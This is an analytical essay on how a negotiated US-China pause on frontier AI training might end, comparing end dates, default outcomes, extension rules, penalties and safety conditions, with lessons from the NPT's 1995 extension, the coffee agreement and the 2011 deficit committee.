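The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, wants a pause to begin before there is a treaty. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the group's position that AI research and development should stop as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese leadership seemed determined to race to superintelligence. Even then, the United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, and would look for ways to slow China down.

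Unlike a calendar date, this would end the pause only when somebody concluded that talks had failed, so nobody could count on unrestricted development resuming on a set day. Failure would lead to a cautious form of competition rather than a simple lapse of the restrictions. But whether talks have failed is a matter of opinion. An official eager to resume development could give up on them after a few months, while one who feared the technology could always ask for another round. President Eisenhower's 1958 offer to renew the halt in nuclear tests each year if talks made progress depended on a similar judgement.

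The plan might still have a deadline in practice. If the United States paused alone, Chinese companies could keep working and would catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that this would take around six months, and Finke puts the American lead at about seven months. Both governments could make similar estimates, so Chinese negotiators would know roughly how long the Americans could wait before losing their lead. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will require many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, and concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary.

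### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Amodei wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

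He qualified this a week later. International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026) quotes a post of 6 December in which he opposed a pause by Anthropic or the United States alone but said he would support a global, verifiable one that included China. He thought the chances of getting one, and especially of keeping it in place for long, were very low, "but we should try." He considers a slowdown more realistic, through regulation in democracies, limits on China's access to chips, some caution by China and a few negotiated restraints.

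Anthropic has also delayed its own next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company postponed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. He says that no incident prompted the decision. As in the 2023 letter, the stated period is a minimum and the aim is to reach a higher standard. Anthropic decides for itself whether it has met that standard, although outside evaluators have begun working inside the company.

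Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic postponed one training run while its other research continued. A delay can therefore hurt a company considerably in the market but do little to slow the technology. A compute cap that did not restrict research would have the same weakness.

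Lifland expects more from waiting periods, which limit the use of new models to improve AI. Amodei proposes requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones, and letting a government agency extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day version.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
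|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates from the AI Futures Project are medians with wide uncertainty. The first row is for a wait that applies throughout the period of rapid AI progress the group expects. The second is for a wait that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. The delays are larger than those from Anthropic's postponed training run because the wait recurs and slows each generation's contribution to the next.

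Each waiting period would end automatically, without negotiation, but the rule would apply again to the next model, so a company could not escape the policy by waiting out one period. Governments would also have no final deadline for agreeing on something better.

On 30 November OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and revise those limits over time, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going past each limit. This would in effect create a series of pauses, each ending when developers passed a safety test. The companies would still need to agree on who judges the safeguards and how to measure ability. OpenAI suggests measuring ability by how accurately a model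 predicts text.

### Washington and Beijing

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has endorsed a pause or said how one should end. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the Trump administration rejected the AI industry's calls for a slowdown in September, citing the race with China. President Trump argued that slowing down would help China catch up, according to Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*. A few days before Amodei's September essay, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, said that if China pulled ahead in AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026)).

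These are strong objections to an American pause that China does not join, and Amodei accepts them. They are weaker against a pause that binds both countries and that each can verify. But a government whose main fear was falling behind would still worry about which country would be better prepared when the pause ended.

China's foreign ministry reacted coolly to the American companies' appeals. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt international efforts to govern AI (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). The next day he was more conciliatory, saying that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control, and that no single country or company could find effective solutions alone (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require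 practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). Chinese authorities had just published a new version of their AI safety framework.

Guo did not say whether China would join a verified pause if the United States did, but he said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. That would fit poorly with the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, in which only the United States and China would make the decisions at first.

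The two governments have started to cooperate on a smaller scale. In September the Americans proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. By November Bessent was describing a dialogue in which they would also exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Neither government has committed to slowing down. Exchanging testing methods could still help if they ever agree to a pause that ends when AI is safe enough, because they would need tests whose results both trusted.

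## Who would gain by waiting out an AI pause?

A government or company will wait out a pause if it expects to do better after a lapse than under the successor agreement on offer. Outsiders can't observe that expectation, but they can compare the models and chips each party would have in a race. The United States has the best models and most of the chips. China is some months behind on models and much further behind on chips.

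### How large is the American lead?

From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, according to the research group Epoch AI. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. In May 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind and called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated.

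Two months later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building web pages. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American officials had until then taken comfort in estimates of a 6 to 12 month lead. That comfort may have been justified. Within a week, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) showed that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

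The latest estimates differ even more. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. By early December the testing firm Artificial Analysis was scoring Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47. Qi Ruifeng (2026), a Chinese AI entrepreneur, explains in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* that the firm changed its tests in late October, adding harder science and software tasks and more private questions. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old tests and twelfth on the new ones. Qi thinks the new tests are the better guide because they measure whether a model can do long and difficult work by itself. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also sees the gap widening, perhaps to nine months.

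An official in Washington can cite a published figure showing an 18-point lead, while an official in Beijing can cite one showing a 3 percent gap. Negotiators who want to believe that their side would do well after a pause lapses can easily find support.

Even the longest of these leads is short compared with a pause of two or five years. What each side did during the pause would probably matter more at the end date than who was ahead at the start.

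### The leading state

The American advantage in chips is much larger than the American advantage in models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. According to Epoch AI, these shares are estimated from customs records, so they could miss smuggled chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also use hardware in other countries remotely, but it still describes China's deficit in computing power as large and growing.

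If a pause lapsed, the country with the most chips could start the largest training runs. An American president could reasonably expect to win the race that followed, so a lapse would have some value to the United States even if the president had doubts about the technology.

The lead in models would be less durable. American companies could keep selling their existing models but could not train larger ones, while better algorithms would improve the training runs that everyone was still allowed. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, 66 times the cap that Scher and colleagues propose. If better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 a year, the low estimate that Barnett cites, a capped run would match GPT-5 after about 3.8 years. At the high estimate, a factor of 60, it would take about a year.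 Restrictions on research would slow this, and newer American models would presumably take longer to match.

One American advantage could therefore shrink during the pause while the other did not, and an American government might want the pause to end while it still had both. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead. A successor agreement would have to offer the United States enough safety to make up for losing that lead.

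### The following state

Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* argues that China has the stronger incentive to pause because it is losing the race. That is a plausible reason to join, since a pause stops the leader from pulling further ahead, but it is a weaker guide to what China would want when the pause expires. A follower might welcome the expiry if it had caught up during the pause, but would have reason to fear it if it were still behind.

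China would need time mainly to develop better chips. DeepSeek designed V4 to run on Huawei's chips, reportedly at Beijing's direction, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. But American officials believe the company trained the model on smuggled Nvidia chips. A pause of a few years would let Huawei work on chips good enough for training, while American companies could not widen their lead in models.

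A pause would also take some things away from China. The White House and the leading American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Without new American frontier models, Chinese developers would have nothing better to copy. An agreement that tracked every new chip would also make chip smuggling harder.

China may also value the race less than Americans assume. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence. He said they want to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and public services, which they could keep doing with existing models. If Chan is right, China would gain less from a lapse than its rivals fear. It would also lose little during a pause, so it might sign readily and then be in no hurry to finish the successor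 agreement. This could change if Chinese leaders came to expect the United States to sprint ahead the day after the pause expired. Chan also points out that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for their own purposes.

### The leading companies and their rivals

A pause on training might suit Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have nearly all of the top ten models in Qi's account. They would keep selling their current models and save the cost of the next training runs, while a compute cap would stop anyone else from training a larger model. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* argues that a slowdown would help every AI company financially, because customers are years away from absorbing what current models can do and revenue could catch up with spending. But the companies would have to slow down together, because any that did so alone would lose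 its position.

This protection would weaken over time. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. If rivals kept improving their algorithms under the cap, customers would eventually have cheaper models of similar quality. A leading company might therefore lobby to extend the pause in its first year but to let it lapse in the fourth, when its main remaining advantage was its larger stock of chips.

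Smaller rivals, by contrast, would do better under a permanent low cap than if the pause lapsed. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Companies in their position can't win by outspending competitors, but under a low cap clever engineering would matter more than money. They would still resent a cap that left their richest competitors as the only sellers of frontier models.

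AI companies could not veto a treaty, but they would lobby governments about it. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier companies in the United States and dozens of strong ones in China. Because there are fewer of them, the American companies could more easily agree on a common position.

### Getting ready during the pause

A compute cap restricts the size of a training run. It leaves alone nearly everything a developer does beforehand.

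| Preparation | Under a compute cap alone | Under the agreement of Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling chips | Free | Allowed, but inspectors track the chips |
| Building data centres | Free | Allowed, but inspectors monitor their use |
| Improving algorithms | Free | Largely banned, though hard to police |
| Planning the next big run and testing its design in small ones | Free | Small runs are free, but much of the research is banned |
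| Training above the cap | Banned | Banned |

Chips are the easiest of these to measure. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If this continued through a two-year pause, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow to about six times its size, and companies would have bought more than four fifths of the final stock during the pause. Growth may have slowed a little recently, but Epoch AI cannot tell whether this is a real slowdown or a lull between chip generations.

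Companies would probably go on buying chips that they couldn't use for frontier training, because they use the same chips to run models for customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output is growing much faster than supply. Soviet preparations for nuclear tests earned nothing until the tests began, whereas a data centre would earn money throughout the pause and could switch to training afterwards.

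The switch would not always be quick, because a large training run needs very fast connections between thousands of chips, while a centre that only serves customers can use slower ones. Some of the recent growth is also specific to running models. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, but raw computing power, which is the better guide to training, grew only 2.6-fold.

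Better algorithms multiply the effect of more chips. Suppose that after two years there are six times as many chips and algorithms have brought a ninefold gain (the low estimate again). A company using the same share of the world's chips for the same number of weeks could then start a training run with more than 50 times the effective compute of its last one.

Existing models can also help with the research. Qi suspects that American companies are pulling ahead partly because they use their models to improve the next ones. They could keep doing this during a pause unless the agreement banned it, and the company with the best model at the start would have the best help with research throughout. This would favour the leader, while time to develop domestic chips would favour China.

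A known end date makes all of this worth more, as Finke warned, because companies can time it. Suppose that being ready to train on the day a pause lapses is worth 30 to a company, and that staying ready costs 2 a month. If the pause will last exactly two years, the company can do nothing for 18 months, spend 12 over the last six, and come out 18 ahead. If the pause could end on any day, the company would have to stay ready all the time and would have spent 48 by the end of the second year, so many companies would not bother. A fixed date also helps them arrange chip deliveries and power contracts for the final months, so they don't pay for hardware that is out of date before they can use it.

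### An illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A successor agreement is worth a total of 100 to a leading state and a following state. Its terms, such as the level of the cap and the rules for inspection, determine how they divide that value. When the pause begins, a lapse would be worth 30 to the leader and 20 to the follower. A deal would therefore be worth 50 more in total than a lapse, and both states would be better off with any terms worth between 30 and 80 to the leader.

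Both then prepare for a lapse, which makes a lapse worth 55 to the leader and 40 to the follower. A deal would add only 5 to their combined total, so the leader's share has to fall between 55 and 60.

| | Leader expects from a lapse | Follower expects from a lapse | Left to gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| After both have prepared | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| After both have prepared, if each overrates its position by 5 | 60 | 45 | −5 |

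In the last row, no deal looks worthwhile to both sides, although some deals would leave both better off. The same mistake at the start would not have prevented a deal, because they would still have seen 40 to gain. Preparation therefore puts an agreement at risk long before it makes one impossible. If the leader makes the demands and all values are equally likely, Fuchs and Skrzypacz's formula gives a 38 percent chance of a deal at the deadline in the first row and an 8 percent chance in the second.

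The example assumes that one side's preparation does no harm to the other, which is doubtful in a race. Suppose instead that each side's preparation also takes 15 away from its rival. A lapse would then be worth 40 to the leader and 25 to the follower, leaving 35 to gain from a deal. But if each government knew all about its own data centres and little about its rival's, the leader would still expect 55 from a lapse and the follower 40, so they would see a gain of only 5 from a deal. Inspectors who told each side what the other had built could correct this without either side giving up any chips.

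How much preparing for a lapse damages the talks therefore depends on what the countries want from one. If both mainly want the medicines and economic growth that better AI would bring, preparation can make a lapse more attractive to both. If they mainly want to be ahead of each other, much of the effect of their preparation cancels out, provided each can see what the other has done.

### If both sides fear the race

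The same numbers can support the opposite expectation. Suppose both states have prepared, and each now believes that a resumed race has a one in ten chance of ending in a disaster it values at −200, a loss twice the value of the whole agreement. A lapse is then worth 0.9 × 55 − 0.1 × 200, or 29.5, to the leader and 16 to the follower. The gain from a deal is 54.5, more than it was before either side prepared.

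Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10 percent, so one in ten is not an unusual figure. Most people would count extinction as far worse than a loss of 200 on this scale. If the loss is large enough, a lapse would be worth less than nothing to either side, however many chips that side had. The end date would then push both sides to settle, as a trial date does when both parties dread the trial.

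Preparation could even strengthen this effect, because a bigger first jump after the pause lapsed would leave less time to notice a problem. A government that saw its rival's data centres filling up might decide that a race would be more dangerous as well as harder to win.

The calculation assumes that the successor agreement would be safe, but a weak one might not be. It also assumes that each government thinks the technology is dangerous no matter who builds it. If a government thought its own developers were careful and its rival's were reckless, or mainly feared what the rival would do with powerful AI, a bigger threat would give it more reason to build powerful AI first. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is partly of this kind. Fear could therefore make a lapse more or less attractive, depending on where a government thinks the danger comes from, and a higher estimate of the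 risk would probably not settle the question by itself.

Both governments have expressed concern about AI's risks, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). But expressing concern commits them to little. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

### What a pause might build

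Governments would know more about each other at the end of a pause than at the start. Continuations proposes a system modelled on nuclear inspections, in which states would declare their largest data centres, account for their chips and admit inspectors at short notice. Centres that draw a gigawatt or more would be hard to hide because they are visible from space and give off a lot of heat. After two years of inspections, each side would know roughly what hardware the other had and whether it had kept its word, which it can't be confident about today.

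That knowledge would shrink the errors in the illustration, at least for hardware. Inspectors can't count ideas, so Scher and colleagues would rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers to monitor research. Each government might still suspect the other of saving up better algorithms to use once the pause expires.

A pause would also give some people a stake in keeping it. Inspectors would owe their jobs and budgets to it. Companies with products built on existing models might not want a new generation to make those products obsolete, and leading developers might still benefit from protection against larger rivals. According to Continuations, a pause would also give China time to build up demand at home and the United States time to fix its energy supply.

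Most of these groups would be content with an extension. They could help prevent a lapse without bringing a successor agreement closer, as happened with the Swiss ban on genetically modified crops. They would also face opponents created by the pause, such as investors who had paid for data centres hoping to use them for training.

### Which way are the payoffs moving?

The most informative evidence available well before the end date would probably be what new data centres are used for. If they filled up with paying customers, the growth in chips would mostly reflect ordinary demand. Companies would be betting that the pause would lapse if they built centres with the expensive connections that only training needs and scheduled many of them to open just before the end date.

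Testers could also measure the best model trained under the cap each year. If these models improved quickly, algorithms would be raising the value of a lapse, and comparing the best American and Chinese capped models would show which country stood to benefit. The testers would need to use the same private questions every year, because Kimi's ranking moved considerably in October when the tests changed. If Chinese companies began to train leading capped models on Huawei's chips, China would have less to fear from a lapse than its 10 percent share of computing power suggests.

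If shares in the leading AI companies rose on days when the talks went badly, that might show that investors expected those companies to gain from a lapse. This would be a noisy measure, since the same news could move the whole market.

Fear of a shared danger is harder to observe, because officials can claim to feel it without giving anything up. The claim would be more convincing if their government gave something up, for example by letting foreign inspectors into its best laboratory or telling its rival about a serious accident there. A government's reaction to an accident would also help show what it feared. One that offered to accept tighter limits on its own companies would probably fear the race itself, while one that sped up its own programme would mainly fear losing.

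## Can the end date be designed to favour agreement?

Negotiators can decide how a pause ends, though they can do little about which country has the most chips. Their five main choices each affect who gains by waiting: how long the pause lasts, what happens if nobody acts by the end date, who can extend the pause and for how long, whether failure to agree brings a penalty, and whether to replace the date with a condition or combine the two.

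### How long should the pause last?

A longer pause is harder to wait out from the start, and it commits governments further into a future they can't foresee. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied how governments usually handle that uncertainty.

Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a limited term can make cooperation more reliable when nobody knows who will gain most from it. A government may keep to terms it dislikes for six years if it can then renegotiate them, but it might break a permanent version or never sign it. Scholars of international relations often assume instead that a government makes a promise credible by binding itself permanently.

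Koremenos tested this on 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004, drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty collection. About 60 percent dealt with problems whose future costs and benefits were highly uncertain, and most had a limited term. Koremenos's chapter *(Re)discovering the continent* puts the share with a limited term at over 80 percent for economic agreements and just over half for environmental ones. Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation* reports that Koremenos found limited terms, averaging five years, in about half of security treaties. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) found that governments chose limited terms more often when uncertainty was greater and when they were more averse to risk.

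The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which raised the price of coffee by giving each exporting country a quota, shows how an end date can help countries agree. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing production wanted room to expand. They could agree because the quotas would last only a few years. The members renegotiated the agreement in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent to 30.8 percent. Koremenos thinks the United States, which joined to keep its Latin American neighbours stable during the Cold War, would probably have refused an agreement without an end date.

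In 1989 the members of the coffee agreement could not agree on new quotas, so they suspended the existing ones, and the world coffee price roughly halved. Koremenos regards the end of the quotas as a success because the problems that had led to them were solved, though coffee growers may have disagreed. The end dates led to one successor agreement after another while the largest importer wanted the arrangement to continue, but they could not save it once the importer no longer did.

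Koremenos's research is good evidence of what governments will sign, and it makes a five-year AI pause look fairly ordinary. It is much weaker evidence of what happens at the end date. The sample contains only agreements that governments concluded, and Koremenos (2009), in *The Continent of International Law*, explains that each agreement is counted once, no matter how often its members extend it. The figures therefore can't show how often a successor agreement was ready in time, or whether short terms did better than long ones.

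Five years also leaves time for algorithms to improve a great deal. Even at the low estimate, a factor of three a year, a training run at a fixed compute cap would by the end match one that used 243 times as much compute at the start.

### What happens if nobody acts?

The default outcome at the end date favours whichever side prefers it, because that side can get what it wants by withholding consent to anything else. The other side has to offer something to change the outcome. A pause that lapses by default therefore favours governments that want to resume development, while one that renews automatically favours governments that are content with the pause.

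An American law of 1992 is the best evidence that the design of the end date matters. It made a ban on nuclear tests the default from a set date, and governments adopted a test ban treaty shortly before that date.

Automatic renewal has a weaker record when a government can leave by giving notice. In December 1934 Japan, whose fleet most worried the Americans, gave the two years' notice required to end the Washington Naval Treaty. Britain, France and the United States used the notice period to negotiate a new treaty, which they signed in March 1936 after Japan had walked out of the talks. The notice clause made Japan's departure slow and public and gave the others time to prepare, but it did not keep Japan in the treaty.

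Governments will also disagree about the default before they sign. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* argues that a state expecting to grow more powerful gives something up when it accepts terms that make it hard to leave. A country that expected to catch up in AI during the pause might therefore insist on an easy exit, while one that expected to fall behind might want automatic renewal.

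A third possible default is gradual relaxation, in which the cap rises on a schedule, perhaps tenfold a year. This would avoid a single large jump in the size of training runs, and inspectors could stay in place while the cap rose. But the side that wanted to resume would get part of what it wanted every year without making a concession, and the other side would never face a final date it feared. None of the moratoria or arms freezes described above loosened on a schedule, so there is no precedent to judge this by.

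### Who can extend it? The Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, bars all its members except five nuclear powers from acquiring nuclear weapons. It had a 25-year term, and its members made it permanent when that term ended.

The American and Soviet drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s had no end date. America's European allies objected, Onderco writes, because they feared for their security and their nuclear industries. An Italian negotiator warned that an "iron corset" that could not adjust to history might burst. Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with governments free to leave on six months' notice. The Soviet Union rejected this exit clause as too easy, and the negotiators settled on 25 years, although Germany had wanted five to ten.

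Under Article X, a conference would meet after 25 years to decide whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The decision required a majority of the members, so no single government could block an extension. Letting the treaty lapse at once was not an option.

By 1995 the European allies supported a permanent treaty. The main doubters were developing countries that thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Many countries without nuclear weapons saw regular reviews and a periodic decision on extension as their only leverage over the nuclear powers, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group.

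Some of them wanted a rolling extension, and the choice was again about the default. In the "green light" version, each new period would begin only if members voted for it. In the "red light" version, each new period would begin automatically unless they voted to stop it.

The conference opened in New York on 17 April. Rauf and Johnson (1995) counted some 80 countries that backed indefinite extension in the opening debate and 10 that opposed it. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) lists three rival proposals. Canada's proposal for indefinite extension eventually had 111 sponsors, more than half the membership. Indonesia and 13 other countries proposed rolling periods of 25 years, and Mexico submitted its own text.

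Canada's side could have won a vote, but it made concessions to get a result that nearly everyone would accept. Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, describe a package that Indonesia and South Africa did much to shape. It included tougher reviews every five years, a promise to complete a test ban treaty by 1996, talks on banning the production of bomb material, and support for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala, then asked delegates to accept only that a majority supported indefinite extension. They adopted the package without a vote on 11 May, a day before the conference was due to close.

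The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably the clearest case of an end date leading to a permanent arrangement with nearly worldwide support, although Malaysia's delegate complained that there had been no consensus and that indefinite extension gave the nuclear powers "a carte blanche". But the members were keeping a treaty they already had, which is easier than writing a new one. The doubters also gave up their leverage in return for promises. The promised test ban treaty was finished on time but has never taken effect, and there is still no treaty on bomb material and no nuclear-free Middle East. The Acronym Institute reports that members disagreed afterwards about whether the extension had depended on the other promises.

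Majority rule would be harder to arrange for an AI pause. Under the agreement Finke imagines, NATO's members would have 32 votes and China one, so China would be unlikely to sign. One possible compromise would let either the United States or China extend the pause if most other members agree. Neither country could then end the pause just by refusing to extend it, though either could still withdraw from the treaty.

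The length of each extension also matters, because each renewal gives governments with a grievance another chance to ask for something. WTO members, for example, argued over whether an extension should last two years or nearly five.

### A penalty for failure: the American deficit committee of 2011

The parties could also agree to punish themselves if they miss the date. The United States Congress tried this in August 2011, after a fight over government borrowing. It gave a committee of six Democrats and six Republicans until 23 November to propose at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion, automatic spending cuts of that size would follow, split between defence and domestic programmes so that both parties would want to avoid them.

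The committee gave up on 21 November, by which time it was too late for a deal because members needed 48 hours to study a costed plan before voting. According to *Agony, Angst, and the Failure of the Supercommittee* (Thurber, 2012), the Democrats proposed savings of $2 trillion to $3 trillion and the Republicans more than $2 trillion. The parties disagreed about who should bear the cost. Republicans offered $300 billion in new taxes, which was too little for the Democrats and too much for Republicans who had pledged never to raise taxes. The large cuts to health programmes that Democrats offered angered their own supporters and were still too small for the Republicans.

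The penalty was weaker than it looked. The cuts would not begin until January 2013, after the next presidential election, so each party could hope to win and then rewrite them. Within a month of starting work, committee members were discussing how to undo some of the cuts, especially to defence. The automatic cuts also raised no taxes and spared Social Security, Medicaid and food stamps, so each party's most important cause was largely safe. The parties also shared the blame, with 55 percent of people in a Gallup poll taken that day blaming both sides equally. The Los Angeles Times' *Super committee fails to agree on deficit-reduction plan* (2011) concluded that leaders had apparently judged failure less damaging than a painful compromise.

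A harsher penalty might not have been enough. Thurber thinks that the parties' refusal to change their positions on taxes and health spending was the biggest single cause of the failure, and that Congress had set up the committee mainly to buy time.

Congress then softened the punishment. It postponed the cuts to 1 March 2013, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* records, and reduced them by $24 billion. The cuts took effect, but four later laws raised the spending limits they had lowered, by a combined total of about $44 billion for 2014 and $153 billion for 2021, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019). Congress found it easier to accept cuts many years away than immediate ones, and helped pay for the increases by repeatedly extending a separate set of automatic cuts, which were due to end in 2021 and now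 run to at least 2029.

Patty Murray, who had helped lead the committee, negotiated the first of those four laws, a bipartisan deal. The cuts may have done more to bring the parties together after they took effect than while they were only a threat. A penalty for letting an AI pause lapse should therefore start on the end date, hurt whoever blocks an agreement, and be hard for that party to cancel.

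The last of these is the most difficult, because no authority stands above governments. Each could deposit money with a neutral country and lose it if they had not agreed a successor by the end date, but a sum large enough to matter to a superpower might deter it from signing. Finke mentions the possibility that signatories could hold digital keys to one another's AI hardware and stop the hardware by withholding them. This penalty would work without the cooperation of the punished country. However, Finke does not assume that such a system will exist, and a government might use its keys to prolong a pause that was supposed to have ended.

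### Adding a condition to the date

A safety condition makes it harder to wait out a pause, and it gives a government that wants to resume development a reason to fund safety research. But the two sides may argue over whether the condition has been met.

A pause can also combine an end date with a condition. If it ends after five years *or* when AI passes a safety test, whichever comes first, a government that wants to resume development can ignore the test and wait for the date. If it ends only after five years *and* a passed test, waiting is not enough, but a government content with the pause can prolong it by disputing the test results.

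Some conditions would be easy to check. Finke suggests requiring each government to publish a plan for handling the job losses and international tensions that advanced AI might cause. But a government could file a poor plan or none. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, governments had to submit new emissions plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by that September. If an AI pause could not end until every member had filed its plan, the slowest member would determine how long it lasted.

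Finke would also like AI companies to expand their existing conditions for releasing models into conditions a treaty could use, and suggests surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks matter most. This work could begin before any pause. Agreement on a test would be more valuable before a pause, because neither government would yet know whether the test would hold it back.

### One clause, changed five ways

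The following clause is based on Finke's plan for five years and perhaps two more:

*The cap on training runs ends five years after this agreement takes effect. The parties may extend it once, for up to two years, if all of them agree.*

Suppose one state is eager to resume training. It values a lapse at 55 and the successor agreement on offer at 45, and each year under the pause lowers its payoff by 4. As in the earlier algebra, signing the successor would end the pause at once. With n years left, the state prefers to wait if 55 − 4n is more than 45, that is, if n is less than 2.5. It would therefore accept the offer in the first half of the pause and refuse the same offer in the second half.

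The other state is content with the pause and strongly wants to avoid a lapse. If it knew the eager state's position, it could raise its offer to just above 55 near the end date, and the two would agree. The end date would then have helped the eager state get a better deal. But if the content state underestimated what the eager state expected from a lapse, it would offer too little and the pause would lapse.

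The table shows the effect each change to the clause would have if the offer stayed at 45. The numbers are invented, so only the direction of each effect matters.

| Change to the clause | When the eager state prefers to wait | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| None | Last two and a half years | It can refuse any extension |
| The pause lasts two years | Throughout | Little time to negotiate |
| The pause continues until all agree to end it | Never, if it expects a long pause | The content state can stall instead |
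| The cap rises in steps, halving the yearly cost of the pause | Throughout | The eager state gains without conceding anything |
| Other members can extend the pause by two years, and are sure to | Last six months, then throughout the extension | The eager state may withdraw |
| Failure costs each side 12 | Never | Someone has to enforce the penalty |
| Failure costs each side 12, but there is an even chance that they cancel it | Last year | Each side bets on cancellation |
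| The pause also needs a passed safety test, with an even chance of six more years | Never | The two sides fight over the test |

In the extension row, the eager state expects two extra years before the extension begins and would lose another 8 by waiting through them, so it holds out only when the original date is less than six months away. Once the extension has begun, no other can follow, so the state can wait out the remaining two years. Allowing further extensions would fix this, but the clause would then work much like automatic renewal.

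In the penalty rows, the effect of a penalty depends on whether the eager state believes it can escape it. A certain loss of 12 reduces the value of a lapse from 55 to 43, which is less than the offer, so the state signs even on the last day. An even chance of escaping the penalty reduces the value only to 49. The deficit committee's members had good reason to think that they could escape at least part of their penalty.

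The changes that do most to discourage the eager state from waiting also make the clause harder for it to accept. Governments would find it easier to agree on these changes early, while each is still unsure whether it will be the eager one. A government that already expects to win a renewed race will probably insist on a short pause and a veto over any extension.
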